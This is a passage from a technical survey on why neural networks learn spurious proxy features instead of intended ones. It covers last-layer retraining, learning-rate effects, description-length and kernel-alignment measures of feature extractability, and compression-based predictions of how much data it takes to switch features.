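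Networks can learn more from the same data if researchers prevent them from reusing what they learned first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network, records the strongest directions in its weights, and trains again while blocking updates along those directions. The second round extracts further information from the data, and researchers don't have to identify the proxy to use the method. The method assumes that the proxy lies in the strongest directions, so it might work less well on fine-tuned language models, where *Shortcuts in the Tail* traced much of the shortcut's influence to weaker directions.

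### Features that are learned but unused

These experiments show that complex features sometimes have no effect on the output, but the network may still represent them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson looked for such features in networks that relied on proxies (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022).

They first trained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and proxy the network handles worst, was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could therefore recognize the birds almost perfectly, but a conflicting background often changed its prediction.

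This network had already been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so it may have learned about birds there. To test networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on stacked images like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, again with a digit on top as the proxy. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a new linear readout to the network's last internal representation, using a balanced set of images in which the digit did not predict the label. The new readout classified the lower image with high accuracy if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When they repeated the experiment with 1% or 5% counterexamples in the original training data, the new readout could also classify cars and trucks, almost as accurately as a network trained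 on them alone.

The strongest interpretation of the slab experiments, that an easy feature prevents a network from learning any other, seems to hold only when the proxy is always right and much simpler than the intended feature. In milder cases, the network learns both but relies mostly on the proxy. Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet result falls between the two, because training made shape harder to decode but didn't remove it.

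If the intended feature is already present, replacing the last layer should be enough to change which feature the network uses. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on four standard tasks by discarding the last layer and fitting a new one to a small balanced dataset.

| Task | Proxy | Worst-group accuracy before and after | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
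| Blond or other hair | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs from MNLI | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic or neutral comments | Mentions of social groups | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group, was never more than about three percentage points better than retraining only the last layer, and it did worse on the first and last tasks. This suggests that the last layer, rather than a missing feature, caused most of the failures that training can correct. But retraining the last layer requires examples in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree, and a designer who doesn't know about the proxy can't easily collect them.

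Retraining the last layer has less effect on texture bias. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The original network either represented shape poorly or in a form that a linear readout couldn't use well.

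### Why a few counterexamples matter

A small share of counterexamples can have a large effect because the error on them stays large. Suppose that 5% of the texts in the language and code example are counterexamples. A classifier that uses only language minimizes its loss by giving 95% probability to the label that language suggests. Its error is then 0.05 on each ordinary text and 0.95 on each counterexample, so in a set of 1,000 texts, the 50 counterexamples affect the weights as much in total as the other 950. The two groups push the language weight in opposite directions, so it stops growing, but both push the code weight up. The code weight still grows at about a fifth of its initial speed, whereas without counterexamples its growth would keep slowing.

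LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a nonlinear version of this competition in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the parity (XOR) of the first two numbers. The third number is the proxy, which disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. A two-layer ReLU network trains on fresh examples at every step, using a logistic loss like the one in the worked example.

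If λ is small enough compared with 1/log d, the network provably comes to rely on the proxy instead of the XOR feature. At first it learns both features at a similar relative rate, but the proxy starts with an advantage that grows with √d. Once the network is confident on most examples, the updates that would strengthen the XOR feature become exponentially small. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the proxy, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the proxy is right and 0% where the proxy is wrong. The proof doesn't assume a fixed kernel, so unlike the theorem in *Gradient Starvation*, it covers networks that learn new internal features.

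With a larger λ, the outcome can change. The proxy stops growing when the network's confidence in it reaches 1 − λ, as in the example with 5% counterexamples. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the XOR feature then grows at a rate proportional to

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

By this formula, it grows about three times more slowly with 1% counterexamples than with 5%, and about 20 times more slowly with 0.1%. The intended feature eventually overtakes the proxy in all three cases, but a designer might stop training long before then.

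LaBonte and Muthukumar haven't proved this for a whole network. In their simulations with d = 100, the proxy suppressed XOR, the intended feature, in a run with 10% counterexamples. With more counterexamples, some neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500 while others continued to compute the proxy, so the network learned both. ResNet-20 needed only 1% counterexamples to learn to represent cars and trucks, so no single threshold seems to apply to all tasks.

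### The learning rate can change the outcome

Training settings also affect which feature a network adopts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data containing a proxy and varied the learning rate, the size of each training step. They generally trained until the network fitted every training example. They then tested it on images in which the proxy was unrelated to the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates for some of these networks.

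| Intended feature and proxy | Counterexamples in training | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and its colour | 2.5% | Plain network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digit and its colour | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Left digit and brighter right digit | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph and digit | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, though training fails if the rate is too large. The same data and architecture can therefore produce a network that relies heavily on the proxy or one that mostly ignores it, depending on the learning rate. The learning rate mattered much less for the plain network, so its effect also depends on the architecture.

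Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to how cross-entropy treats confident errors. Large training steps make the weights grow quickly, and the scores grow with them. While the network still relies on the proxy, it becomes more confident in both its correct answers on ordinary examples and its wrong answers on counterexamples. A counterexample has about 63 times the loss of an ordinary example when their scores are −3 and 3, and about 2,400 times the loss when they are −6 and 6. If 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples, their share of the total loss rises from about 62% to 98%, so the training steps increasingly correct the errors that the proxy causes.

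High confidence therefore has two opposite effects. It removes the learning signal from examples that the proxy gets right, which is gradient starvation, and it makes the few remaining errors dominate the loss. The second effect requires counterexamples, so by this account a large learning rate shouldn't help when the proxy is always right. Accuracy closely tracked the largest share of the loss that counterexamples reached during training, which supports this explanation. But this is a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues don't claim to fully explain the mechanism.

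Other settings can have a similar effect. When Barsbey and colleagues varied momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, ResNet-18's accuracy on coloured digits ranged from 68.4% to 91.2%. When they varied the number of examples per step, it ranged from 68.4% to 90.3%. But when Shah, Tamuly and colleagues searched over the learning rate, the number of examples per step, momentum and weight decay, their networks still relied on the simple feature that was right only 95% of the time. That feature's values were close to zero in the examples where it was uninformative, so it may never have produced the confident errors that a large learning rate amplifies.

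## Measuring how extractable a feature is

In the slab experiments, researchers knew which feature was simplest because they had built the data. For natural features such as "is in Spanish" and "contains code", a designer has to measure *extractability*, meaning how easily a classifier can decode the feature from the input or from a network's internal representation.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

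Comparing the accuracy of probes trained on each feature can hide differences in extractability, because many features reach nearly the same high accuracy while needing very different amounts of data. Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets around grammatical rules, and BERT learned the intended feature with over 99% accuracy in all of them when trained on that feature alone. A measure that also counts the effort of learning ranged from 93 bits for the easiest of these features to 443 bits for the hardest.

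Accuracy can also rank features incorrectly by how extractable they are. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they used a control task from earlier work that assigns each word a random tag, which stays the same in every context. These tags follow no pattern, so a probe can only memorize them word by word. Yet at ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones. That layer represents each word without its context, so a probe can look up the word's random tag but can't always tell whether the word is being used as a noun or a verb.

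Probes do well even on networks with random weights. When Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo above its lowest layer, probe accuracy on part-of-speech tagging at the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

### Prequential description length

Voita and Titov propose counting the bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a classifier, its random starting values and its training method. They then proceed as follows:

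1. The sender splits the labels into blocks, usually of increasing size.
2. The sender transmits the first block with a *uniform code*, which treats all possible labels as equally likely. A yes-or-no feature costs one bit per label.
3. Both sides train the classifier on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the classifier's probabilities to encode the next block. A label that the classifier gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90%, 1 bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%.
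5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label, and the sender adds up the bits.

The total is the *prequential description length*:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block. The bits are the classifier's logarithmic loss on labels it has not yet trained on, so no message has to be sent.

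The sender doesn't transmit the classifier's weights, because the receiver can train an identical copy. A complicated rule still requires a longer message, because the classifier predicts badly until it has seen enough examples to learn the rule.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 texts labelled for two yes-or-no features, one easy and one hard.

| Labels in the block | Easy feature, bits per label | Easy feature, total bits | Hard feature, bits per label | Hard feature, total bits |
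|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.5 | 300 |
| **1,000** | | **220** | | **655** |

The ratio of easy to hard is 220/655, or 0.34. A uniform code would take 1,000 bits for either feature.

On a graph of bits per label against the number of labels seen, each block is a rectangle as wide as the number of labels it contains and as high as its loss per label. The description length is the total area of the rectangles, whereas final accuracy depends only on the right-hand end of the graph. A feature that the classifier learns from few examples therefore has a shorter description length than a harder feature, even if both eventually reach the same accuracy.

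In Voita and Titov's experiments, the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173, although accuracy was higher on the random tags. Encoding also took more bits with the randomly initialised network than with the trained one, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

They trained their first classifier on 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time, up to 50%. These ten training sets add up to about 100% of the data, so measuring one feature takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run on it. A version that needs less compute trains a single classifier in one pass through the data and records its loss on each small batch before training on that batch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this version with batches of ten examples.

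Another way to measure description length is the *variational code*, which directly counts the precision of the classifier's weights as part of the length. Voita and Titov found that it ranked features much as the prequential code did and also removed unneeded neurons from the probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each kept 33 and 49 of them for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. In earlier work on images, the variational code was much less efficient than the prequential one, so the two may not agree on every task.

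*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length as the basis for a theory of which solution a network will learn, whereas the methods above use it as a measurement.

### Why the total can exceed the uniform code

When a classifier guesses at random on a yes-or-no feature and gives both answers a probability of 50%, encoding each label takes one bit. If it is still right only half the time but gives its chosen answer a probability of 94%, encoding a label takes 0.09 bits when it is right and 4.06 when it is wrong, for an average of about 2.1. Classifiers trained on a small early block often overfit in this way.

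Lovering and colleagues ran into this problem with artificial sequences of ten numbers. With 200,000 sequences, a uniform code would take 200 kilobits. Detecting whether the first and last numbers were equal took 398 kilobits, while detecting whether the number 1 appeared anywhere took 0.29 kilobits.

A length of 398 kilobits therefore reflects the classifier's overconfidence as well as the difficulty of the feature. If the sender used the uniform code whenever it was shorter, the total could not exceed 200 kilobits. The ratio between these two features would change by at least a factor of two, but their order would stay the same.

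### Other measures

The *mean activation difference* takes less compute because it requires no training. A researcher runs labelled examples through the network, averages the internal representations of each class and measures the distance between the two averages. In the earlier linear classifier, with inputs of ±3 for language and ±1 for code, the distances are 6 and 2.

This distance matters for training because a linear readout's weights first move along the difference between the class averages, as in the single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues analysed. The distance also captures amplification, which the accuracy of the best possible linear probe does not. But it ignores how widely each class is spread, and it can miss nonlinear features. For example, when the feature is the parity of two random digits, both classes have the same average input, so the distance is zero.

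A researcher can also probe an untrained network, as Hermann and Lampinen did. Besides coloured shapes, they used images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. In an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%. As with other accuracy measures, two features that both reach 100% would look equally easy to extract. A designer who plans to fine-tune a pretrained network should probe that network instead, because it is where training will start.

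*Kernel alignment*, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes it, is higher when more of a feature lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. For the neural tangent kernel at the start of training, one measure of it is

A = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ²

where λᵢ is an eigenvalue and cᵢ² is the share of the feature that lies along the matching eigenvector. For the linear classifier, if all four cells of the grid are equally full, language has nine times the alignment of code, but only three times the mean activation difference. The two measures agree on the order but not on the size of the gap, so a ratio from one isn't comparable with a ratio from the other.

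Kernel alignment can predict how hard a task is for real networks, not just for fixed kernels. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) labelled CIFAR-10 images with the kernel's eigenfunctions and trained networks on those labels. Ranking the tasks by alignment was a good guide to how hard they were for the networks.

But the starting kernel can greatly overstate the difficulty of learning a function that is built up in stages. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) analyses a sawtooth wave made by applying the same simple function L times. The number of examples kernel regression needs grows at least as fast as 4^L, which is about a million for L = 10. The theoretical minimum for deep networks grows only as a polynomial in L, but that minimum assumes the best possible learning method, and gradient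 descent may need more examples.

*Excess Description Length* (EDL) is a recent variant of the prequential measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, introduced it to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or draws out an ability it already has. They subtract the cost of encoding the same number of new labels with the finished model:

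EDL = L − n × (final loss on test examples)

where n is the number of training labels. The difference is the amount of information about the task that the network has absorbed from the labels.

EDL doesn't measure how easy a feature is. In the worked example, if the final loss is the same as in the last block, EDL is 220 − 50 = 170 bits for the easy feature and 655 − 500 = 155 bits for the hard one. These are almost equal, even though the hard feature's description length is about three times the easy one's. EDL is also close to zero both when the network has already learned the feature and when the labels are random, because training doesn't improve its predictions of new labels in either case. EDL is more useful alongside the description length, where it can show whether a long description length is due to how much the network had to learn or to unpredictable labels.

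| Measure | What it requires | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability from the untrained network | Labels for each feature and a probe | Before any training of the network | Easy features can all reach 100% |
| Mean activation difference | Labels for each feature and one pass through the network | Before the main run | Ignores spread within classes and can miss nonlinear features |
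| Kernel alignment | Labels for each feature and the network's gradients on every example | Before the main run | Ignores features that the network learns by changing its kernel |
| Prequential description length | Labels for each feature and a series of training runs | Before the main run | Depends on the training settings and the amount of data |
| Excess Description Length | A finished training run on the feature and a test set | After that run | Near zero for both known and unlearnable features |

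Prediction depth, which also requires a trained network, is another candidate.

### Choices that change the answer

Voita and Titov keep the language model fixed and train only the probe, while Lovering and colleagues let every parameter change. The first method measures how easily a new classifier can read a feature from an existing representation. The second also counts features that the network could make easy to read with small adjustments. The choice of method should match the planned training. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which describes the experiment with Spanish code, trains classifiers both by fine-tuning the whole model and by fitting a linear probe to its activations.

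**Probe capacity.** Voita and Titov repeated their comparison of real and random tags with ten probes of different sizes. At the lowest layer, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags, which wrongly suggests that those are easier to extract, but all ten gave shorter description lengths for the real tags. The comparison didn't include linear probes, since all ten had at least one hidden layer. For a linear probe, the parity of two raw digits would be as hard to predict as random labels.

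A feature's measured extractability can depend on the layer probed. Encoding part-of-speech labels took 173 kilobits using ELMo's lowest layer, 96 using the next and 115 using the top. The upper two layers had nearly the same accuracy, and which scored higher depended on the random seed. Comparing two features at a different layer may therefore change the ratio between them, and perhaps their order. Hermann and Lampinen, however, found the same ranking of colour, shape and texture at every layer they probed, although the accuracies varied.

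The first block adds the same number of bits for every feature. In the worked example, it accounts for 100 of the easy feature's 220 bits. Without it, the ratio would be 120/555, or 0.22 instead of 0.34. A large first block therefore makes features look more alike.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that more data can reverse a ranking of representations. In its example, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of d digits. One representation is a copy of the label with some errors, and the other is the raw digits. If 10% of the copies are wrong, encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits, however many examples the classifier has seen. An ideal learner with the raw digits can work out the rule exactly, and needs about d bits in total. For d = 100, the noisy copy therefore needs fewer bits than the raw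 digits for 100 labels (47 compared with about 100) but far more for 1,000 labels (469 compared with about 100).

Whitney and colleagues avoid this dependence by setting a target loss in advance and counting only the loss above it. They call this measure *surplus description length*. With a target of 0.5 bits per label, the easy feature in the worked example has a surplus of 50 bits and the hard one has 155. More data wouldn't change these figures as long as the loss stayed at or below the target.

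Whitney and colleagues warn that description lengths from small datasets can vary a lot with the order of the examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) therefore averages over five random seeds. For one pair of features in GPT-2, the description lengths were 282 ± 31 for the proxy and 137 ± 24 for the intended feature, a ratio of 2.06 ± 0.42. With that much variation, a ratio close to 1 would be weak evidence of which feature is easier to extract.

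To measure how extractable one feature is, the designer has to compare examples that differ only in that feature, such as Spanish and English prose for language, or Spanish code and Spanish prose for the presence of code. Comparing Spanish code with English prose wouldn't show how extractable either feature is by itself, because both features differ.

Both comparisons use Spanish prose, so only one of the grid's two missing cells has to be filled to measure both features. Lovering and colleagues use this design for their grammatical tasks, where examples of the intended feature without the proxy are often hard to produce. On the artificial sequences, they could also measure the intended feature without the proxy. The two methods ranked four features in the same order but gave different lengths for the hardest one, 398 and 607 kilobits.

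### The circularity objection

Researchers measure description length for a trainable network by training the same architecture, often from the same starting parameters, to predict the feature. The main run then trains that network on labels that match the feature. A critic could object that this is barely a prediction, because it amounts to observing that a network quickly learns a feature such as language and then forecasting that it will learn that feature.

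The researcher measures each feature alone, before the features compete. A run that compares Spanish prose with English prose contains no code, so it can't show what the network will do when language and code both predict the label. The researcher then predicts that the feature with the shorter description will win that competition, and this prediction can be wrong. The intended feature may be more reliable than the proxy, or a large learning rate may give the counterexamples more influence. The network may also learn both features and combine them.

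The objection has more force against description length as an explanation. Saying that a network sorts texts by language because it learns language from fewer examples doesn't explain why it needs fewer examples. The mean activation difference and kernel alignment come closer to explaining this, because they identify a property of the network's starting state that makes one feature faster to fit. But they leave out much of what happens in training, so although they are less circular, they may also be less accurate.

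A practical version of the objection is that a designer who has Spanish prose could skip the measurements, train the classifier and test it on those texts directly. For a single pair of features, this is probably less work and certainly more reliable. Measuring features separately makes more sense when there are many of them, because 20 features form 190 pairs but need only 20 measurements. It would also be more useful if measurements on a small network carried over to a large one, since large networks can be hard to measure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* gives description lengths for GPT-2 but not for its larger version because of hardware limits.

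Lovering and colleagues say they haven't established whether extractability causes a network to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training a model on a related task, such as analysing sentence structure, to make the intended feature easier to extract. If the model then needed fewer counterexamples to adopt that feature, this would be evidence that extractability affects which feature a model uses.

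## How cue frequency and the amount of data change the choice

Extractability describes a feature and a network, but the training set also affects which feature the network adopts. *Frequency* is the share of training examples that show a cue, such as the share of texts in Spanish. It differs from the counter-evidence rate, which is the share of examples where the proxy and the intended feature disagree. For an agent that could seek a coin or run right, the counter-evidence rate is roughly the share of levels where the coin isn't at the right-hand end. The total number of examples can also matter, even when both shares stay the same.

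Experiments often change the amount of data, the cue's frequency and the rate of counter-evidence at the same time. In MNLI, full word overlap occurs in 0.6% of sentence pairs and points to the wrong answer in 0.07% of all pairs. McCoy and colleagues enlarged this training set with HANS-like pairs. If half of the new pairs broke the overlap rule, the additions also raised the cue's frequency to 7.7% and the counter-evidence rate to 3.6%. BERT's improvement on HANS therefore doesn't show which change was responsible.

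### Frequency without competition

One experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) varied only frequency. The researchers trained small networks to output four unrelated features of the same input. The two easy features each copied one binary digit, and the two hard features were each the parity of four digits. In each pair, one feature was present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth.

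The networks learned all four features perfectly, but in the last hidden layer, the rarer feature of each kind accounted for less of the variation between inputs than the common one. The researchers suggest that common features in effect receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that learning order can't fully explain such differences. When researchers trained a network on a hard feature first, the gap between it and an easy feature narrowed but didn't close.

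This experiment shows that frequency affects how strongly a network represents a feature. Because each feature predicted its own label, the experiment doesn't show which feature the network would use if several predicted the same label.

### Large clusters have more influence

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses the competitive case for a linear network trained with squared loss. It assumes that the training examples fall into clusters, each with a weight π equal to its share of the examples. If 10% of the texts in the language and code example were counterexamples, Spanish code and English prose would each have a weight of 0.45, and Spanish prose and English code would each have a weight of 0.05. Examples are scattered around the centre of their cluster, and s is the variance of this scatter in any one direction, averaged over all the examples.

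The formulas are simplest when the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, at a distance of 1 from the origin. Each cluster then has a direction of its own, with eigenvalue λ and influence w:

λ = s + π

w = π / (s + π)

The eigenvalue again sets the speed of learning, and influence is the size of the weight the network puts on that direction after training. The table compares a cluster of weight 0.45 with one of weight 0.05.

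| Variance s | Eigenvalue, large cluster | Eigenvalue, small cluster | Influence, large cluster | Influence, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The large cluster has about 6.5 times the influence of the small one when the variance is 1, but only about 1.2 times when it is 0.01. The variance matters because all the examples vary randomly along the small cluster's direction, so putting weight on that direction adds noise to every output but improves the answers for only 5% of the examples. When the variance is small, the added noise is negligible, so fitting every cluster gives the lowest loss.

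Suppose there are two large clusters and two small ones, as in the language and code example, each with a variance of 1. A classifier with these weights would correctly label about 76% of new examples from the large clusters, but only 54% of those from the small ones. If the variance were 0.01, it would correctly label nearly all examples from both.

A large difference in learning speed can also come with a small difference in final influence, and vice versa. In the tight clusters, the network fits the large cluster's direction almost eight times as fast but ends up using both directions about equally. In the scattered clusters, the speeds differ by only 38%, but the influences differ greatly.

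The influence formula describes the linear function with the lowest loss, so it doesn't depend on the kernel staying fixed. Neither longer training nor more examples in the same proportions would change the result.

The right angles are a simplification, since Spanish code and Spanish prose have Spanish in common. The paper also limits its claims to clusters whose centres are at similar distances from the origin, because a more distant centre raises the eigenvalue but can lower the influence. A small experiment with a two-layer ReLU network, which isn't restricted to linear functions, gave a similar result. Changing the weights of four clusters of points in a plane moved the boundary between the classes when the clusters were widely scattered, but when they were tight, the boundary depended only on their positions.

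### Why the theorem on linear networks still holds

This is consistent with the theorem of Hermann and colleagues that two-layer linear networks have no availability bias, because the theorem concerns the scale of features, not their frequency. It assumes two clusters of equal weight, with the two features agreeing at the centre of each, so there are no clusters of counterexamples whose weight could change.

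The theorem also assumes very little scatter. As s approaches zero in the influence formula, w approaches 1 for every cluster, regardless of its weight. Frequency therefore has no effect on final influence in this limit.

The results also use different standards. In their experiments, Hermann and colleagues count reliance on a cue as bias only when it exceeds that of an optimal classifier. The influences in the table are those of the linear function with the lowest squared error on those data. A linear network can therefore rely heavily on a frequent cue without relying on it more than the best linear function does. Such a network will still do badly on new data where counterexamples are common, which is a problem for a designer who wants it to use the intended feature.

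### Image datasets with few counterexamples

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* extends the analysis to image classifiers. In four of the five datasets, the proxy matched the label in 95% of training examples. Those four datasets were digits with a colour, digits with a patch, Waterbirds, and photographs of dogs and cats with dark or light fur. The fifth was CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women.

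For Waterbirds, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy on test images in each group, averaged over five runs. The training set shares are approximate, calculated from the 95% match and the 78% of birds that are land birds.

| Group | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 74% | 99.4% |
| Water bird on water | 21% | 92.7% |
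| Land bird on water | 4% | 76.0% |
| Water bird on land | 1% | 47.2% |

Accuracy falls as the groups get smaller, as the cluster formula would suggest. But a network that used the background and was also biased towards predicting "land bird" could produce the same order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cluster size.

The researchers also compared the kernel alignment of the true labels with that of a "shortcut label", and found higher alignment for the shortcut label. They defined this label by what the trained network predicted for most images in each group. For Waterbirds, it separates water birds on water from everything else. The comparison therefore describes a network that has already been trained, and the shortcut label was bound to match the network's predictions fairly well. Even so, it matched them only slightly better than the true label did, at about 83% compared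 with 82% for Waterbirds and 95.3% compared with 95.1% for CelebA. For Waterbirds with cross-entropy, the difference in alignment was 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 across runs.

Kernel alignment also doesn't separate how easy a shortcut is to learn from how reliable it is. It rose both when the researchers enlarged the patch on the digits and when they made the shortcut match the true label more often.

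In the dog and cat photographs, pretraining reversed the preference. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied more on fur colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, relied more on the species. In both cases, the preferred feature had the higher kernel alignment. The two networks learned from the same photographs, so the frequencies in the training set couldn't have predicted both results.

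Kernel alignment wrongly predicted which cue the network would follow in another test, where ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The background had lower alignment than the true label, but the network's predictions ended up closer to the background. The paper's explanation is that the network first learned to call every bird a land bird. The true label matches that prediction more often than the background does, which raised the true label's alignment.

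### Penalizing large outputs doesn't remove the preference

According to the influence formula, which was derived for squared loss, frequent cues can dominate even when the loss doesn't reward ever larger scores. Some researchers attribute shortcut learning to cross-entropy, which does keep rewarding larger scores. If that were the only cause, spectral decoupling should prevent shortcut learning, because it penalizes large outputs.

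Adding the penalty to squared loss divides every influence by the same number, so in the example with a variance of 1, the large cluster would still have 6.5 times the influence of the small one. With cross-entropy, the penalty can shift the balance between features, but the paper proves that the ratios approach those of squared loss as the penalty becomes very strong.

The image experiments fit this result. Networks trained with a moderate penalty still learned the shortcuts and were about as accurate as networks trained without the penalty. On coloured digits, the networks reached about 92% accuracy with every loss, compared with over 98% for networks trained on ordinary digits. Spectral decoupling may still reduce gradient starvation, but it doesn't reliably remove a preference that comes from the proportions of the training set.

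### How much data it takes to abandon a proxy

In the linear example, more data in the same proportions would not help. It can help when the network is able to represent a rule that predicts the labels better than the proxy does. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* proposes a formula for the amount of data required. It assumes that training ends at the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

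total cost = model cost + N × excess data cost

Here N is the number of training examples. The model cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The researchers estimate it from the part of the prequential description length above the final loss. The excess data cost is how many more bits per label the rule needs than the best possible predictions.

Suppose the proxy has a model cost of 200 bits and an excess data cost of 0.30 bits per example, while the intended feature costs 2,000 bits and 0.05 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 500 bits for the proxy and 2,050 for the intended feature, so the theory predicts that the network will use the proxy. With 50,000 examples, they are 15,200 and 4,500, so it predicts the intended feature. The totals are equal at

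N = (2,000 − 200) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 7,200

The switch would come later, at 15,200 examples, if the intended feature were harder and had a model cost of 4,000 bits. It would come earlier, at 3,600 examples, if the proxy were less reliable and had an excess data cost of 0.55 bits.

The formula also connects the counter-evidence rate to the size of the dataset. Suppose the intended feature predicts every label and its model again takes 1,800 more bits to describe than the proxy's. The number of extra bits needed to encode the data with the proxy then depends only on how often the proxy is wrong.

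| Counter-evidence rate | Proxy's excess cost per example | Examples needed for the switch | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 bits | 6,300 | 314 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 22,300 | 223 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 158,000 | 158 |

When the rate of counterexamples falls by a factor of fifty, the number needed only halves. By this theory, then, the number of counterexamples matters much more than their share of the dataset. A designer could get enough of them by collecting more data at the same rate, but adding a few hundred directly would be far cheaper. If there are no counterexamples at all, the theory predicts that the network will adopt the proxy however large the dataset is.

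### When more data makes a network less robust

More data can also lead a network away from the intended feature. Some training sets contain complex cues that predict the labels better than the intended feature does, but only in that data. For instance, if some labels are wrong, a network might do better in training by memorizing which websites tend to supply texts labelled "code", but this rule would fail on texts from new websites.

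Suppose that such a rule takes 20,000 bits to describe and adds no excess bits when encoding the data. Its total description length falls below that of the intended feature in the earlier example after 18,000/0.05, or 360,000, examples. The network would then use the simple proxy below 7,200 examples, the intended feature between 7,200 and 360,000, and the complex cue above that. In the middle range, the preference for simple rules keeps the network from adopting the complex cue, which takes too many bits to describe. This range could be empty if the complex cue took few enough bits to replace the simple proxy directly.

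The upper limit exists only if another cue can explain some labels that the intended feature can't. If the labels were perfectly reliable, a complex cue couldn't improve on the intended feature.

### Predicted and observed switches

The researchers tested the theory by training networks to predict whether coloured handwritten digits were at least five. In the test of the lower limit, the digit always gave the correct label, and the colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on the digit.

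In the test of the upper limit, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and colour alone gave no information about the label. Each image also had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels drawn from one of two banks of 50 random patterns. The bank determined which colour went with which label, so a network that had memorized the patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label. As the dataset grew, the networks relied more on the digit, then less as they began to use the watermarks.

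To predict these switches, the researchers measured each feature's cost separately by shuffling the other features so that they carried no information. They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes and measured reliance on each feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. They placed the observed switch at the dataset size where shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

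Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switches correlated at 0.976. When the colour was less reliable, the switch to the digit happened earlier, and larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch away from the digit. These count as advance predictions here because the costs came from separate training runs. Unlike a ranking of features by extractability, they also forecast how much data it takes to change the outcome.

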